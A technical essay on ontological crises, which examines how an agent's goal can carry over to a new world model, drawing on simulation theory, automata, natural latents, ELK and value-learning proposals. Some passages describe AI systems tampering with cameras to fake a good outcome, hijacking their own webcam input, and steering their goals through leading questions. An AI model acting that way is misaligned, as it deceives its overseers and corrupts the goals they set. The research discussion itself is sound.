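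Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations* extends Lynch and Vaandrager's simulations to systems with probabilities. A forward simulation now assigns each old state a probability distribution over new states, and a backward simulation assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc's φ has the same form as a backward simulation, but Hasuo's conditions must hold exactly, while de Blanc looks for the best approximation.

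Let b(s)(u) be the probability that a backward simulation b gives to old state u when the new state is s. For every new state s, event a and old state v, it must satisfy

$$\sum_t P_{\text{new}}(s\xrightarrow{a}t)\,b(t)(v)\;\le\;\sum_u b(s)(u)\,P_{\text{old}}(u\xrightarrow{a}v).$$

On the left side, we take a step in the new model and then translate the result, while on the right side we translate first and then take the step in the old model. Similar conditions apply to initial states and to stopping.

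If nobody waters the seed and 0.6 of the seeds in the old model are live, b can send "planted" to "live" with probability 0.6 and to "dud" with probability 0.4, and both sides of the inequality are equal at every step. If only half of the old seeds were live, the planting step would limit the probability of "live" to 0.5 but the sprouting step would require at least 0.6, so no backward simulation would exist. A forward simulation doesn't work even when the fraction is 0.6, because a planted seed can fail and a live one can't.

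Hasuo proves that if either kind of simulation exists, no finite trace is more probable in the new model than in the old one. Conversely, if no finite trace is more probable in the new model, there is a backward simulation from the new model to some third model and a forward simulation from that third model to the old one.

This requirement is much stricter than ordinary refinement. If every run eventually stops, the probabilities of the complete traces add up to 1 in each model. One trace can't become less likely in the new model unless another becomes more likely, so the two models must give every trace the same probability. An agent that changed models to get better predictions can't meet this requirement.

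Hasuo also leaves out systems that combine probabilities with open choices, such as a model in which the agent hasn't chosen its actions. Fixing a plan leaves only the probabilities, so the agent could check each plan separately. In the seed example, the old model passes the check when the plan is to leave the seed alone and fails when the plan is to water it.

For endless traces, *Coalgebraic Infinite Traces and Kleisli Simulations* (2015) also requires a backward simulation to be total, which means that the probabilities it gives to the old states must add up to 1. Without this condition, b could give every old state a probability of 0. Both sides of the inequality would then be 0, so b would satisfy it without translating anything. An agent needs totality anyway, because it can't calculate an expected utility if some of the probability is missing.

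### Three rules for using a prediction

An agent could deal with an unknown prediction in at least three ways. It could average over the possible predictions, as above. It could pick whichever prediction gives the highest utility. Or it could pick a prediction and receive the utility only if that prediction comes true.

Picking the prediction with the highest utility is wishful thinking. The agent would always pick "sprout" and give the seed a utility of 1, whether or not it watered the seed. It would also refuse to exchange the seed for a seedling with a guaranteed utility of 0.9, although the unwatered seed is worth only 0.6.

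The formal conditions for prophecy variables don't prevent this mistake. A proof can safely exclude the runs in which a prediction is wrong, because for each of them there is another run with the correct prediction. But an agent that picks "sprout" and ignores the runs in which the seed fails is ignoring the outcomes it should be trying to avoid.

Holding the agent to its prediction solves this problem. If the agent picks "sprout", it gets 1 if the seed sprouts and 0 if the seed doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 without water and 0.9 with water. Averaging gives the same values.

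The two rules agree here only because a dud is worth nothing. Suppose a dud had a utility of 0.5, perhaps because it makes good compost. The values would then be:

| Rule | Leave the seed alone | Water the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over predictions | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Pick the best prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Pick a prediction and be held to it | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An agent held to its prediction gets no credit for the compost if it picked "sprout". It would exchange an unwatered seed for something with a guaranteed utility of 0.7, even though the seed is worth 0.8 on average. In general, if no utility is negative,

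$$\max_p P(p)\,U_p\;\le\;\sum_p P(p)\,U_p\;\le\;\max_p U_p,$$

where U_p is the utility if prediction p is correct. Holding the agent to one prediction can make it too pessimistic, and letting it pick freely can make it too optimistic.

Averaging is therefore the right rule when the agent can calculate the probabilities. Holding the agent to a prediction is still useful for yes-or-no goals about endless trajectories, because it turns the prediction into an action and so lets the agent plan one step at a time.

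### Guesses that need only the past

An automaton for such a goal resembles a reward machine, but it may allow more than one next state after an event. A common type, the Büchi automaton, accepts an endless sequence of events if some series of choices of next state takes marked transitions infinitely often. The best choice may depend on events that haven't happened yet, so each choice is an implicit prediction.

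The agent can make these choices as it goes along, with the goal counted as achieved only if its own series of choices is accepted. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) note in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of acceptance then can't exceed the true probability of achieving the goal. An accepted series of choices proves that the goal was achieved, so the agent can't get credit for a goal it didn't achieve by guessing optimistically.

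However, the probability of acceptance can be much lower than the probability of achieving the goal. In one of their examples, the automaton accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but has to guess each letter in advance. If the letters are chosen by coin tosses, the goal is certain to be achieved, but the probability of guessing every letter correctly is 0.

Henzinger and Piterman (2006), in *Solving Games without Determinization*, looked for automata that avoid this loss even against an opponent, and called them "good for games". These are the history-deterministic automata mentioned earlier, for which Eve can always make her choices from the events so far. They prove that a player can win a game with a given goal exactly when she can win the version in which she also makes such an automaton's choices. To win the second version, she combines a strategy for achieving the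 goal with a strategy for making the automaton accept any sequence of events that achieves it.

Henzinger and Piterman wanted to avoid converting the automaton into a deterministic one, which never has more than one possible next state for a given input. The standard conversion could turn an automaton with n states into one with 12ⁿn²ⁿ states, and the programs available at the time could handle only about ten states. Their automata can also be very large, with up to 2ⁿn²ⁿ states, but have a much simpler structure.

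The success of a guess may also depend on whether the world can react to it. Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini (2025), in *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness*, consider an automaton that can keep guessing the next letter and needs to be right only once. If an opponent writes down the whole sequence in advance, random guessing eventually succeeds with probability 1. With two letters, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. But if the opponent sees each guess before choosing the next letter, the opponent can make every guess wrong. The weather is like the sequence written in advance, because it doesn't depend on what the agent predicts. A competitor who learns of the agent's prediction may be more like the opponent who sees each guess.

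### Eventually staying safe forever

Hahn and colleagues ask the corresponding question for Markov decision processes (MDPs), where the agent faces chance instead of an opponent. They call an automaton good for MDPs if letting the agent make the automaton's choices doesn't reduce the best achievable probability of success in any finite MDP. At each step, the agent then chooses both an ordinary action and the automaton's next state.

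An agent whose goal is to eventually stay safe forever may be in danger any finite number of times first. A simple automaton for this goal has two states, "waiting" and "committed". While waiting, the agent can commit at any step, which amounts to predicting that there will be no more danger. It fails if a dangerous event occurs after it commits, or if it never commits.

Suppose the agent is walking along a mountain road towards a valley. At each step, it has a 0.1 chance of reaching the valley, where it is safe forever, a 0.45 chance of staying on the road with a rockfall, and a 0.45 chance of staying on the road without one. The agent is certain to reach the valley eventually, so the true probability of achieving the goal is 1.

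If the agent commits while it is still on the road, it has to reach the valley before the next rockfall. The chance of this is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.45}\approx 0.18.$$

But if it waits until it is in the valley and then commits, it is certain to succeed. The goal sets no deadline, so waiting carries no penalty.

This works in every finite Markov decision process for the same reason. If the agent follows a suitable strategy, it almost surely ends up in a set of states it never leaves, where every transition that can happen keeps happening. Once there, the agent can tell from the model whether danger will return, and it can commit if danger won't.

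Against an opponent, the same automaton fails. The opponent can keep the agent safe until it commits, then cause one rockfall and no more. The agent is eventually safe forever, but its commitment was wrong. If the agent never commits, it fails even if the opponent does nothing. The automaton is therefore good for MDPs but not history-deterministic.

The example also assumes that the agent can see when it has reached the valley. If it could observe only rockfalls, it would have to infer its position from how long ago the last one was. Committing would succeed with a probability of about 0.33 after one safe step, 0.92 after five in a row, and 0.998 after ten. The agent could always improve its chances by waiting longer, but it would fail if it waited forever.

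*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) states that every omega-regular goal has an automaton that is good for MDPs. These goals include everything that linear temporal logic can express. An agent that can see the state of a finite new model never needs an oracle for omega-regular goals.

This doesn't solve the problem of the seed. The theorem lets us replace an automaton with another that accepts the same sequences and can postpone its guesses. We could similarly change the old model so that seeds become live or duds only when they sprout or fail. But the agent wanted a live seed in the pot before then, and the changed model has no state for a live seed that hasn't sprouted. A goal that assigns utilities to the old states limits how much we can change those states.

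### Learning when to commit

An agent that can calculate the best strategy from its model will know when to commit, but one that learns by trial and error may commit too early and then never find out that its behaviour would have achieved the goal.

Hahn and colleagues tested this with five boxes of twelve chocolates. At each step, the agent chooses a box and takes a chocolate from it, unless the box is empty. The goal is for the total number of chocolates to eventually stay odd forever. To achieve this, the agent has to take at least 13 chocolates, emptying one box and leaving an odd total, and then keep choosing the empty box. Until it empties a box, the total alternates between odd and even, so any commitment fails almost immediately.

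They compared two automata that are both good for MDPs. One lets the agent commit whenever the total is odd. The other requires two odd totals in a row, which can happen only if the agent has chosen an empty box. With the same training settings, the agent reliably learned the best strategy only with the more cautious automaton.

In another test, the agent succeeded if one condition held forever from some point on or if another kept recurring forever. Early events misled the agent about which would happen. It learned better with an automaton that let it withdraw a wrong commitment than with one that made every commitment final. Allowing withdrawals doesn't bring back wishful thinking, because the agent still succeeds only if one of its commitments holds in the end.

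### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The agent may not know the new model's exact probabilities. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) study models that give only a range for each probability. To find out what the agent can guarantee, they let an opponent called "nature" choose values within these ranges, possibly different ones at each step.

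Automata that are good for MDPs are still sufficient if nature can't reduce a possible transition's probability to zero. If it can, the agent needs an automaton that is good for games.

For example, suppose a red or a blue bus arrives every hour, and the goal is for red buses to keep coming forever or for blue buses to do so. This goal can't fail, because at least one colour has to arrive infinitely often. But suppose the automaton requires the agent to commit to one colour at some point. If the chance of a red bus can be anywhere from 0 to 1, it can drop to 0 after the agent commits to red and stay there, so that only blue buses come. If the chance has to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, both colours keep coming with probability 1 however it varies, and the agent can safely commit to either.

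When nature can't remove transitions, the calculations are also much easier. Bahmani and colleagues ran their algorithms on drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions. They argue that nature can't remove transitions in models learned from experience, because every transition the agent has observed gets a positive probability. This only partly reassures me, because a transition the agent has never observed may get a probability of zero even if it is possible. An agent that had never seen a rock fall in the valley would commit as soon as it arrived there, and would be wrong if a rock then fell.

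## Why a matching old state may still leave the goal undefined

Suppose an agent's old model includes a sealed box with a hidden colour, either red or blue. The colour never changes and never affects anything the agent could observe. The agent's goal is for the box to be red. The agent then adopts a new model in which boxes have no colour.

The new model refines the old one, and a state map exists, because the agent can map every box to "red". The box looks the same from outside, the old model allows a box to start red, and no later step conflicts with that mapping. Mapping every box to "blue" meets the same conditions, but the transferred goal has a utility of 1 with one map and 0 with the other.

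Auxiliary variables don't help, because nothing in the box's past shows its colour and nothing in its future depends on it. The agent could add a variable that starts as "red" or "blue" and never changes, which would meet the conditions for both history and prophecy variables. But this only copies the colour back into the new model, and the agent could not learn from any observation which value is right.

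The choice of map can change what the agent does. Suppose it runs a box factory, and its goal adds 1 for each red box and subtracts 1 for each blue one. With one map it should make as many boxes as it can, and with the other it should destroy the ones it has.

For the box, the sum that De Blanc's fitting procedure minimises is smallest when φ gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so a goal of having a red box gets a utility of 0.5. This number comes from the symmetry between the colours, not from evidence. If the old model had also allowed green, the procedure would give each colour a probability of one third, and the utility would fall to 0.33 without any change to the box. The agent could use the old model's probabilities instead, but it could never check or revise them.

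### Three ways for information to be missing

A property can be hidden without causing this problem. The number of cans in the drinks machine is also hidden, but unlike the colour of the box, it affects what can happen. If the two columns contain l and r cans, customers could buy l + r cans and then get a coin back. The old model can match this only if its single column contains exactly l + r cans, so adding the two columns is the only possible state map. This is true even if nobody ever empties the machine, because a state map has to work for everything the new model allows.

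The new state can therefore fail to determine the old one for three reasons. It may not record a fact about the past, such as whether anyone opened the jar, in which case the trace so far is enough. The old state may depend on a fact about the future that isn't settled yet, such as whether the seed will sprout, in which case the agent needs the trace up to the day it sprouts or fails. Or the new model may not draw the distinction at all, as with the colour of the box. Even the complete trace then fits both an old trajectory in which the box is always red and one in which it is always blue.

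But a goal can pass this test and still fail to preserve what someone valued. Suppose that in the old model, water becomes holy when a priest blesses it, and the goal is to have holy water. The new model includes priests and blessings but not holiness. Formally, this is the same as the jar. One bit that records the blessing gives a state map, and the transferred goal is to have water that a priest has blessed. This might satisfy someone who valued the ceremony. Someone who thought the blessing changed the water itself has lost what they valued, even though the transferred goal is well defined.

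### Valuing things that may not exist

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn what people want, argues that human values depend on hidden variables in people's own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others, and infer these from what they see and hear. They care about the real state of these things, not just their own estimates of it. For example, someone may want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether this is true.

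The essay also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A better model of the world could still include the missing person, who is also out of sight, but it might include nothing that corresponds to a ghost.

The "pointers problem" is to find out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the hidden variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but the things the person values may be undefined in a better model. The AI can't solve this just by watching what the person does, because their choices depend only on their estimates of the hidden variables and don't show how they value things they can't affect.

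### Translating the new model or simulating the old one

In other cases, the new model contains the answer, but it is hard to extract. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after the real one is gone.

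To predict such a video, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. As a test case, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. They then compare two reporters:

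- The direct translator calculates each variable in the people's model from the predictor's variables. If the predictor lists what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond on the list and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

People can answer the training questions correctly, so both reporters give the same answers in training. But when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

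In this report's terms, the translator is a state map, while the simulator is more like an agent that keeps running its old model on the trace. Running the old model worked for the jar because that model was deterministic. A person's model of the vault isn't, because the same video could show a diamond or a picture of one. Running it therefore gives only a best guess, which doesn't use what the new model contains about the tampering. If the tampering is perfect, refinement can't rule out the simulator's answer, because an old trajectory in which the diamond never moved has the same trace.

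Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training favour the translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, since the simulator has to include the people's whole model and the translator only has to define their concepts. But the simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to connect people's concepts to molecules, then atoms, then fields. At some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

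Another idea is to penalise reporters for relying on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator has to wait until it has computed the video. But suppose the robber tampers with the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as the predictor has computed what people will believe can then answer before the translator, and its answer may be wrong.

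The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the worlds that fit the observations. This is like tossing a coin to decide the colour of the box, except that the question about the diamond has a right answer.

### When another model must contain the same variable

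Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one model's hidden variable must be a function of another's. Suppose someone takes photographs of an ordinary painted box from two sides, and call the photographs X₁ and X₂. The old model explains what they have in common by the box's colour, C, while the new model uses some other hidden variable, N. We need three conditions:

- **Agreement:** both models give the same probabilities to every possible pair of photographs.
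- **Mediation:** given N, the photographs are independent, so N explains everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either photograph alone is enough to work out the colour, so C = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

N therefore determines C. For any value of N, let q be the probability that the box is red given that value. The photographs are independent given N, so the chance that the first shows red and the second doesn't is q(1 − q). But both always show the same colour, so q(1 − q) = 0, and q must be 0 or 1.

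If C also satisfies mediation, Wentworth and Lorell call it a natural latent ("latent" means hidden). They prove that, among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents are guaranteed to have a translation into every model that meets the agreement and mediation conditions. The new model might use the first photograph, X₁, as its hidden variable. This satisfies mediation because once we know X₁, seeing it again adds no information about X₂. For the guarantee to cover this model, X₁ alone must determine C. The same argument applies to X₂.

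The result also holds approximately. Suppose mediation fails by at most ε bits, and each photograph leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about C. Then

$$H(C\mid N)\le \varepsilon+2\delta,$$

where H(C | N) is the average uncertainty about the colour that remains once we know N. For example, suppose red and blue are equally likely, and each photograph independently shows the wrong colour 1% of the time. Then δ is about 0.08 bits. If N explains everything the photographs have in common, it leaves at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the colour, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. But the bound measures information and not utility, so an unlikely mistake could still be very costly.

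This result doesn't help with the sealed box, because no observation gives information about its colour, but it does help identify goals that are likely to carry over to a new model. *The Pointers Problem* similarly argues that even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, so "tree" probably corresponds to something in the alien's model too.

Temperature is another promising case. Wentworth and Lorell point out that separate regions of a gas in equilibrium all give nearly the same estimate of its temperature, and are roughly independent once the temperature is known. This could help de Blanc's agent, which wanted to control a temperature and then switched to quantum physics. But Wentworth and Lorell's example treats the regions' detailed states as the observations, and classical and quantum physics describe those states differently. The agent would need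 observations that both models share, such as the readings of several thermometers.

### The conditions don't mention time

The proof is the same whether the two observations come from different times or different places. If they come from different times, natural latents tend to be properties that last. Wentworth and Lorell describe a system in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest is randomly scrambled. That constant part is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last.

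Suppose we observe the seed's pot in March, before anything has sprouted, and again in May. The March observation doesn't show whether the seed is live, so redundancy fails. If both observations are instead photographs of the pot in May, each shows whether there is a seedling, and the theorem implies that the new model's hidden variable determines whether the seed was "live". But this variable may describe the pot in May, and the theorem doesn't imply that the new model's state in March contains this information.

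Similarly, if two cameras filmed someone opening the jar on Monday, the new model's description of Monday must include the opening, but its description of Tuesday might not. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss history or prophecy variables. Their theorem seems to show only that the information must be somewhere in the new model, so the agent may still need one of these variables to bring it into the present state.

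### How much the guarantee is worth

Most probability distributions don't have an exact natural latent (*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*), and 1% of noise is enough to destroy one (*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*). In the example with unreliable photographs, neither photograph determines the colour with certainty, so redundancy holds only approximately. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the approximate version of the theorem.

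That version allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* uses a channel that transmits a million-bit message to show how much a small disagreement can matter. One agent is almost certain that the message arrives unchanged, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, while the second agent's is empty.

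This is a serious limitation for an agent in an ontological crisis. If the agent changed models because the new one made better predictions, the two models don't agree exactly, and even a small difference could remove the guarantee. The essay later gives a bound that allows for disagreement, but it applies only to one way of constructing natural latents and gets weaker with more observations.

A commenter on the essay asked whether this instability is a fault, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts scientists use. That seems reasonable for concepts used only for prediction. But if the first agent's goal was about the message, 50 bits of evidence could leave it with a good model of the channel and no variable for its goal to refer to.

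## What proposals for ontological crises assume about the past and the future

Whether a goal survives a change of model depends partly on what its utility function takes as input. De Blanc's utility function takes only the present state, so it can't score a closed jar or a planted seed unless that state contains the right record or prediction. Other proposals use the agent's observations, its whole history, an old model kept for evaluation, or a set of examples. They don't discuss history or prophecy variables, so any conclusion about how they would handle the jar and the seed is an inference.

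### Goals about observations

Hutter's AIXI does not need to translate its goal when its model changes. Its hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and output predicted observations and rewards. If new evidence favours quantum physics over classical physics, AIXI gives more weight to different programs, but the reward is still a number in each program's output.

For the jar, a record of the past is still needed, but it is in the operator's notebook instead of the agent's model, because the operator has to remember whether anyone has opened the jar before sending the reward. For the seed, the operator can wait until it sprouts and then send the reward, so no prediction is needed.

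An agent could also value complete sequences of observations, for example by assigning 1 to every sequence in which it never sees the lid come off. The agent needs only one bit of memory for this. But it would achieve this goal even if someone opened the jar while its camera was off, and it could switch the camera off itself. De Blanc's objection that a reward is only a proxy therefore applies to these goals too. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If AIXI's goal were to see pictures of diamonds, it could build another agent to take over its webcam and show it those pictures.

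It is hard to give AIXI the goal of making real diamonds. One of its programs might contain a model of every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms inside an arbitrary program that predicts the webcam's output.

### Goals about histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that values interaction histories. A history contains all the agent's actions and observations since it started. The agent may be unsure which utility function is right, so it has a probability distribution over utility functions that depends on the history. If h is a complete history up to the last step the agent plans for, its value is

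$$\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The agent chooses actions by the expected value of the histories that could follow. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone has to judge each action by the utility function it will have after taking it.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to U₁, which requires that nobody ever open the jar, and 0.3 to U₂, which only requires the jar to be closed at the end. If someone takes the lid off and puts it back, the resulting history scores 0 under U₁ and 1 under U₂, so its expected value is 0.3. A new world model doesn't change either function, because both refer to visible events. The seed isn't a problem either, for the same reason as with goals about trajectories.

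The drawback is that a history records everything the agent saw but doesn't label any of it as a diamond or a happy person. If the goal concerns something hidden, the utility function has to include a theory of how that thing relates to the observations. That theory is a world model, and it may be the one the agent has just abandoned.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent first infer a model from its history and then compute utility from that model. This is meant to prevent self-delusion, where an agent achieves its goal by manipulating its own observations. The designers don't know in advance what model the agent will learn, so they have to write specifications that the agent can match to structures in that model.

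The agent can repeat this matching after each change of model. But if its latest model describes the jar only by temperature and lid position, nothing in the present state matches "a jar that nobody has opened". The agent still has its history, so it could add a bit that records whether anyone has opened the jar, but only if something prompts it to look for one.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) defines utility over trajectories within a given world model. Utility can therefore depend on the jar's past and the seed's future, but moving the utility function to a different world model is a separate step.

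### Keeping the old model for evaluation

An agent could use any model for prediction but assign value only with its original concepts. For the jar, this means running the old model alongside the new one, which works because the old model is deterministic.

The main objection is that the old model will become unreliable as its predictions fail. If the agent observes something the model rules out, no old state fits. If the model can explain the observation, it still returns a state, but the explanation may be wrong.

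Take the four-cell corridor again, and suppose that in the old model each step has a 0.01 chance of failing and leaving the agent where it was. The corridor really has five cells and no step ever fails. An agent that walks right from the left end still sees neither end after three steps. The old model explains this as a failed step and puts the agent in the third cell with a probability of

$$\frac{2\times0.01\times0.99}{2\times0.01\times0.99+0.01^2}\approx 0.995.$$

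The next step takes the agent to the right end, as the old model now expects. This is good enough for de Blanc's goal, which is to stand at the right end. But if the goal also subtracted a point for every failed step, the agent would lose a point on each crossing and might avoid crossing. More evidence wouldn't help, because the agent can't replace the model it uses for evaluation.

The agent that can only believe in classical atoms, and ends up valuing diamond outside an imaginary computer, has a severe form of this problem. Arbital points out that it would behave in the same way if it believed in quarks but didn't care about worlds made of them. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to such worlds and values them all at a constant c. If a plan a would make V(a) diamonds in the remaining worlds, its expected utility is

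$$0.999\,c+0.001\,V(a).$$

The first term is the same for every plan, so the agent's choices depend entirely on worlds that it considers very improbable.

### Finding the old objects in the new model

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would probably decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus plus its electrons, and go on wanting diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding. He thought nobody had yet proposed a formula for it. De Blanc's procedure arguably counts as one, but only for small finite models.

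Yudkowsky suggests writing a program that finds diamonds in a model by searching for things with the right structure, such as units that each bind to four similar units in a tetrahedron. The agent could run the program again whenever its model changed. Another idea is to identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

Both ideas work better for goals about diamonds than for goals about unopened jars. To tell an unopened jar from one that has been opened and reclosed, the program would have to search the model's trajectories instead of its states. It could then also find planted seeds that later sprout.

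Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is about whether an agent should try to keep such goals at all. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and stop caring about it, or value the motion as they had valued warmth. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes X's place in the utility function.

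He admits that consistency alone doesn't favour this response, since an agent that has stopped valuing warmth is consistent too. He appeals instead to people who haven't decided yet. Ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere doesn't seem sensible to them.

Heat is an easy case because the particles' motion is part of the present state, whereas the goal for the jar depends on the past and the goal for the seed on the future. The principle also supports valuing facts about the past and the future, but it doesn't explain how to find them. It is also unclear what to do if one old concept covers several things. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

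### Model splintering

A concept often works because several features occur together. Stuart Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when a new model includes situations where some of those features occur without the others. *Technical model refinement formalism* describes a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A feature is something like temperature, and an environment specifies the values of all the features.

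An environment can be either a momentary state or a whole history, depending on the features. If every feature takes a time as input, as in "the temperature in room 3 at 12:01", a single environment can describe the world's whole history. If the features are just the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, an environment describes one moment.

To transfer a reward function R, Armstrong uses a map q from some or all of the new environments to the old ones. It must cover every old environment, and the new reward function must satisfy

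$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*)).$$

This has the same form as de Blanc's transferred goal, so the choice of features matters. Suppose the features describe only the present and leave out the jar's temperature. The new model then has two environments for the jar, closed and open, so a map from them can't cover the old model's three, where a closed jar can be clean or tainted. The seed raises the same problem, because the old model splits "planted" into "live" and "dud".

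If an environment is a whole history, it includes every opening of the jar and whether the seed sprouts. The map can use this information, and the agent can average over whatever it doesn't yet know.

But unlike a state map, q doesn't have to respect observations or transitions. If we add temperature back in, q could send cold closed jars to "clean" and warm ones to "tainted" and still cover all three old environments. The formalism also requires the new model's probabilities, translated through q, to be at least as good as the old ones. This might rule out such a map, but the standard for "good" is an unspecified mix of accuracy and simplicity.

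Armstrong also uses "refinement" to mean nearly the opposite of what computer scientists mean by it. His new model must cover everything in the old one and can add more. His definition therefore allows the discovery that cans sometimes jam in the drinks machine, which the computer scientists' definition rules out. It also allows the discovery that the machine can't be refilled and holds at most twenty cans, but only if the new model keeps the longer runs as environments with zero probability. His definition is more useful for agents whose old models made false predictions, but it guarantees less. The map may not apply to a jammed can, and then the equation doesn't constrain the new reward.

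Armstrong allows a feature to have no value or several values. White light, for example, has no height and many frequencies. A feature splinters if there is no single natural way to extend it to the new model, either because there are several natural extensions or because there are none. These two cases call for different responses. The agent can compare several extensions or ask which one people want, but it has nothing to compare when there are none, as perhaps for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

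### Learning the goal again from examples

A commenter on Yudkowsky's diamond problem objected that the problem comes from trying to define diamond directly in terms of the agent's model. The commenter argued that if an agent has learned what a programmer is from its observations, it should be able to use the same method again after its model of physics changes.

*Reward splintering for AI design* describes an agent that, roughly, keeps a set of examples labelled with rewards and goes back over them whenever it adds a feature to its model. In one case, people click a button to show whether an interaction made them happy, and a happy click earns a reward of 1. The agent later learns to recognise smiles and finds that smiling matched the reward almost perfectly in its examples. It then meets people who smile and leave without clicking, so it is unclear whether the goal was about clicks or smiles.

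The examples must contain more information than the old model needed. An agent that had stored only the clicks couldn't have searched its records for smiles. Photographs of closed jars wouldn't show whether anyone had opened the jars before, but videos that started when someone filled the jars would.

The agent can measure how much its candidate rewards conflict. Let f(r) be how well candidate r fits the examples, with a penalty for complexity, and let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the agent could achieve. The measure is

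$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

The measure is zero if some plan is best for every candidate. Suppose one candidate counts jars that nobody has opened, another counts closed jars, and each has a fit of 0.5. The agent can save either a crate of three unopened jars or a crate of five jars that someone has opened and closed again. The best achievable values are 3 for the first candidate and 5 for the second, so the first term is 4. With the two candidates mixed, the first crate is worth 3 and the second 2.5, so the second term is 3 and the measure is 1. If the first crate held five unopened jars, saving it would be best for both candidates, and the measure would be 0.

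When the measure passes a threshold, the agent can become more conservative, for example by giving more weight to the candidate that scores a plan lowest. It would then save the three unopened jars. But conservative choices can also do harm. In the box factory, every box counts against the goal on one of the two maps, so an agent that considered only the worst case would destroy the boxes it had.

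The agent can also ask people for more labels. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) treats retraining during deployment as essential for extending values to a new model. However, a capable agent may be able to predict which questions will lead people to say that reclosed jars are clean and which will lead them to say the opposite, so it would be choosing its own goal when it chose what to ask.

Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of what it values as a fact about the past. Suppose the owner already meant either U₁ or U₂, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a leading question gets the answer "reclosed jars are clean" in either case. Then

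$$P(U_1\mid \text{answer})=\frac{0.7\times 1}{0.7\times 1+0.3\times 1}=0.7.$$

The answer changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask a leading question.

This works only if the owner had something definite in mind. *Reward splintering for AI design* asks whether people who can't form new memories can be truly happy, and treats the answer as a judgement call. If nobody has made that judgement yet, the goal's meaning is still open, and the agent can affect it by choosing which questions to ask, much as it could affect the seed's outcome by watering it. The proposal eventually has the agent use its own judgement, with some extra conservatism.

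*OPINE-World* (2026) avoids the transfer problem because its agent starts without a known goal. The agent explores the game-like environments of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and learns the objects, the rules and the reward together. It keeps a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses alongside a program for the reward. An agent can use rewards from the environment to find out which hypothesis was right, but not to find out what its owner meant.

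### Revising the goal

Perhaps an agent shouldn't preserve a goal whose concepts have failed. Suppose the jar contains food, and its owner wanted nobody to open it because they believed opening it would spoil the food. The agent learns that warmth spoils food much more than opening the jar does. If it translates the old goal exactly, it will keep the jar closed but leave it on a hot windowsill, when it should put it in the fridge.

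Yudkowsky allows for this. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that they valued the fluid. When they learn that there is no such fluid, they can go back to their liking for warmth and work out again what it implies, without having to look for the thing most like caloric, which might be electricity. He recommends the same for someone who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.

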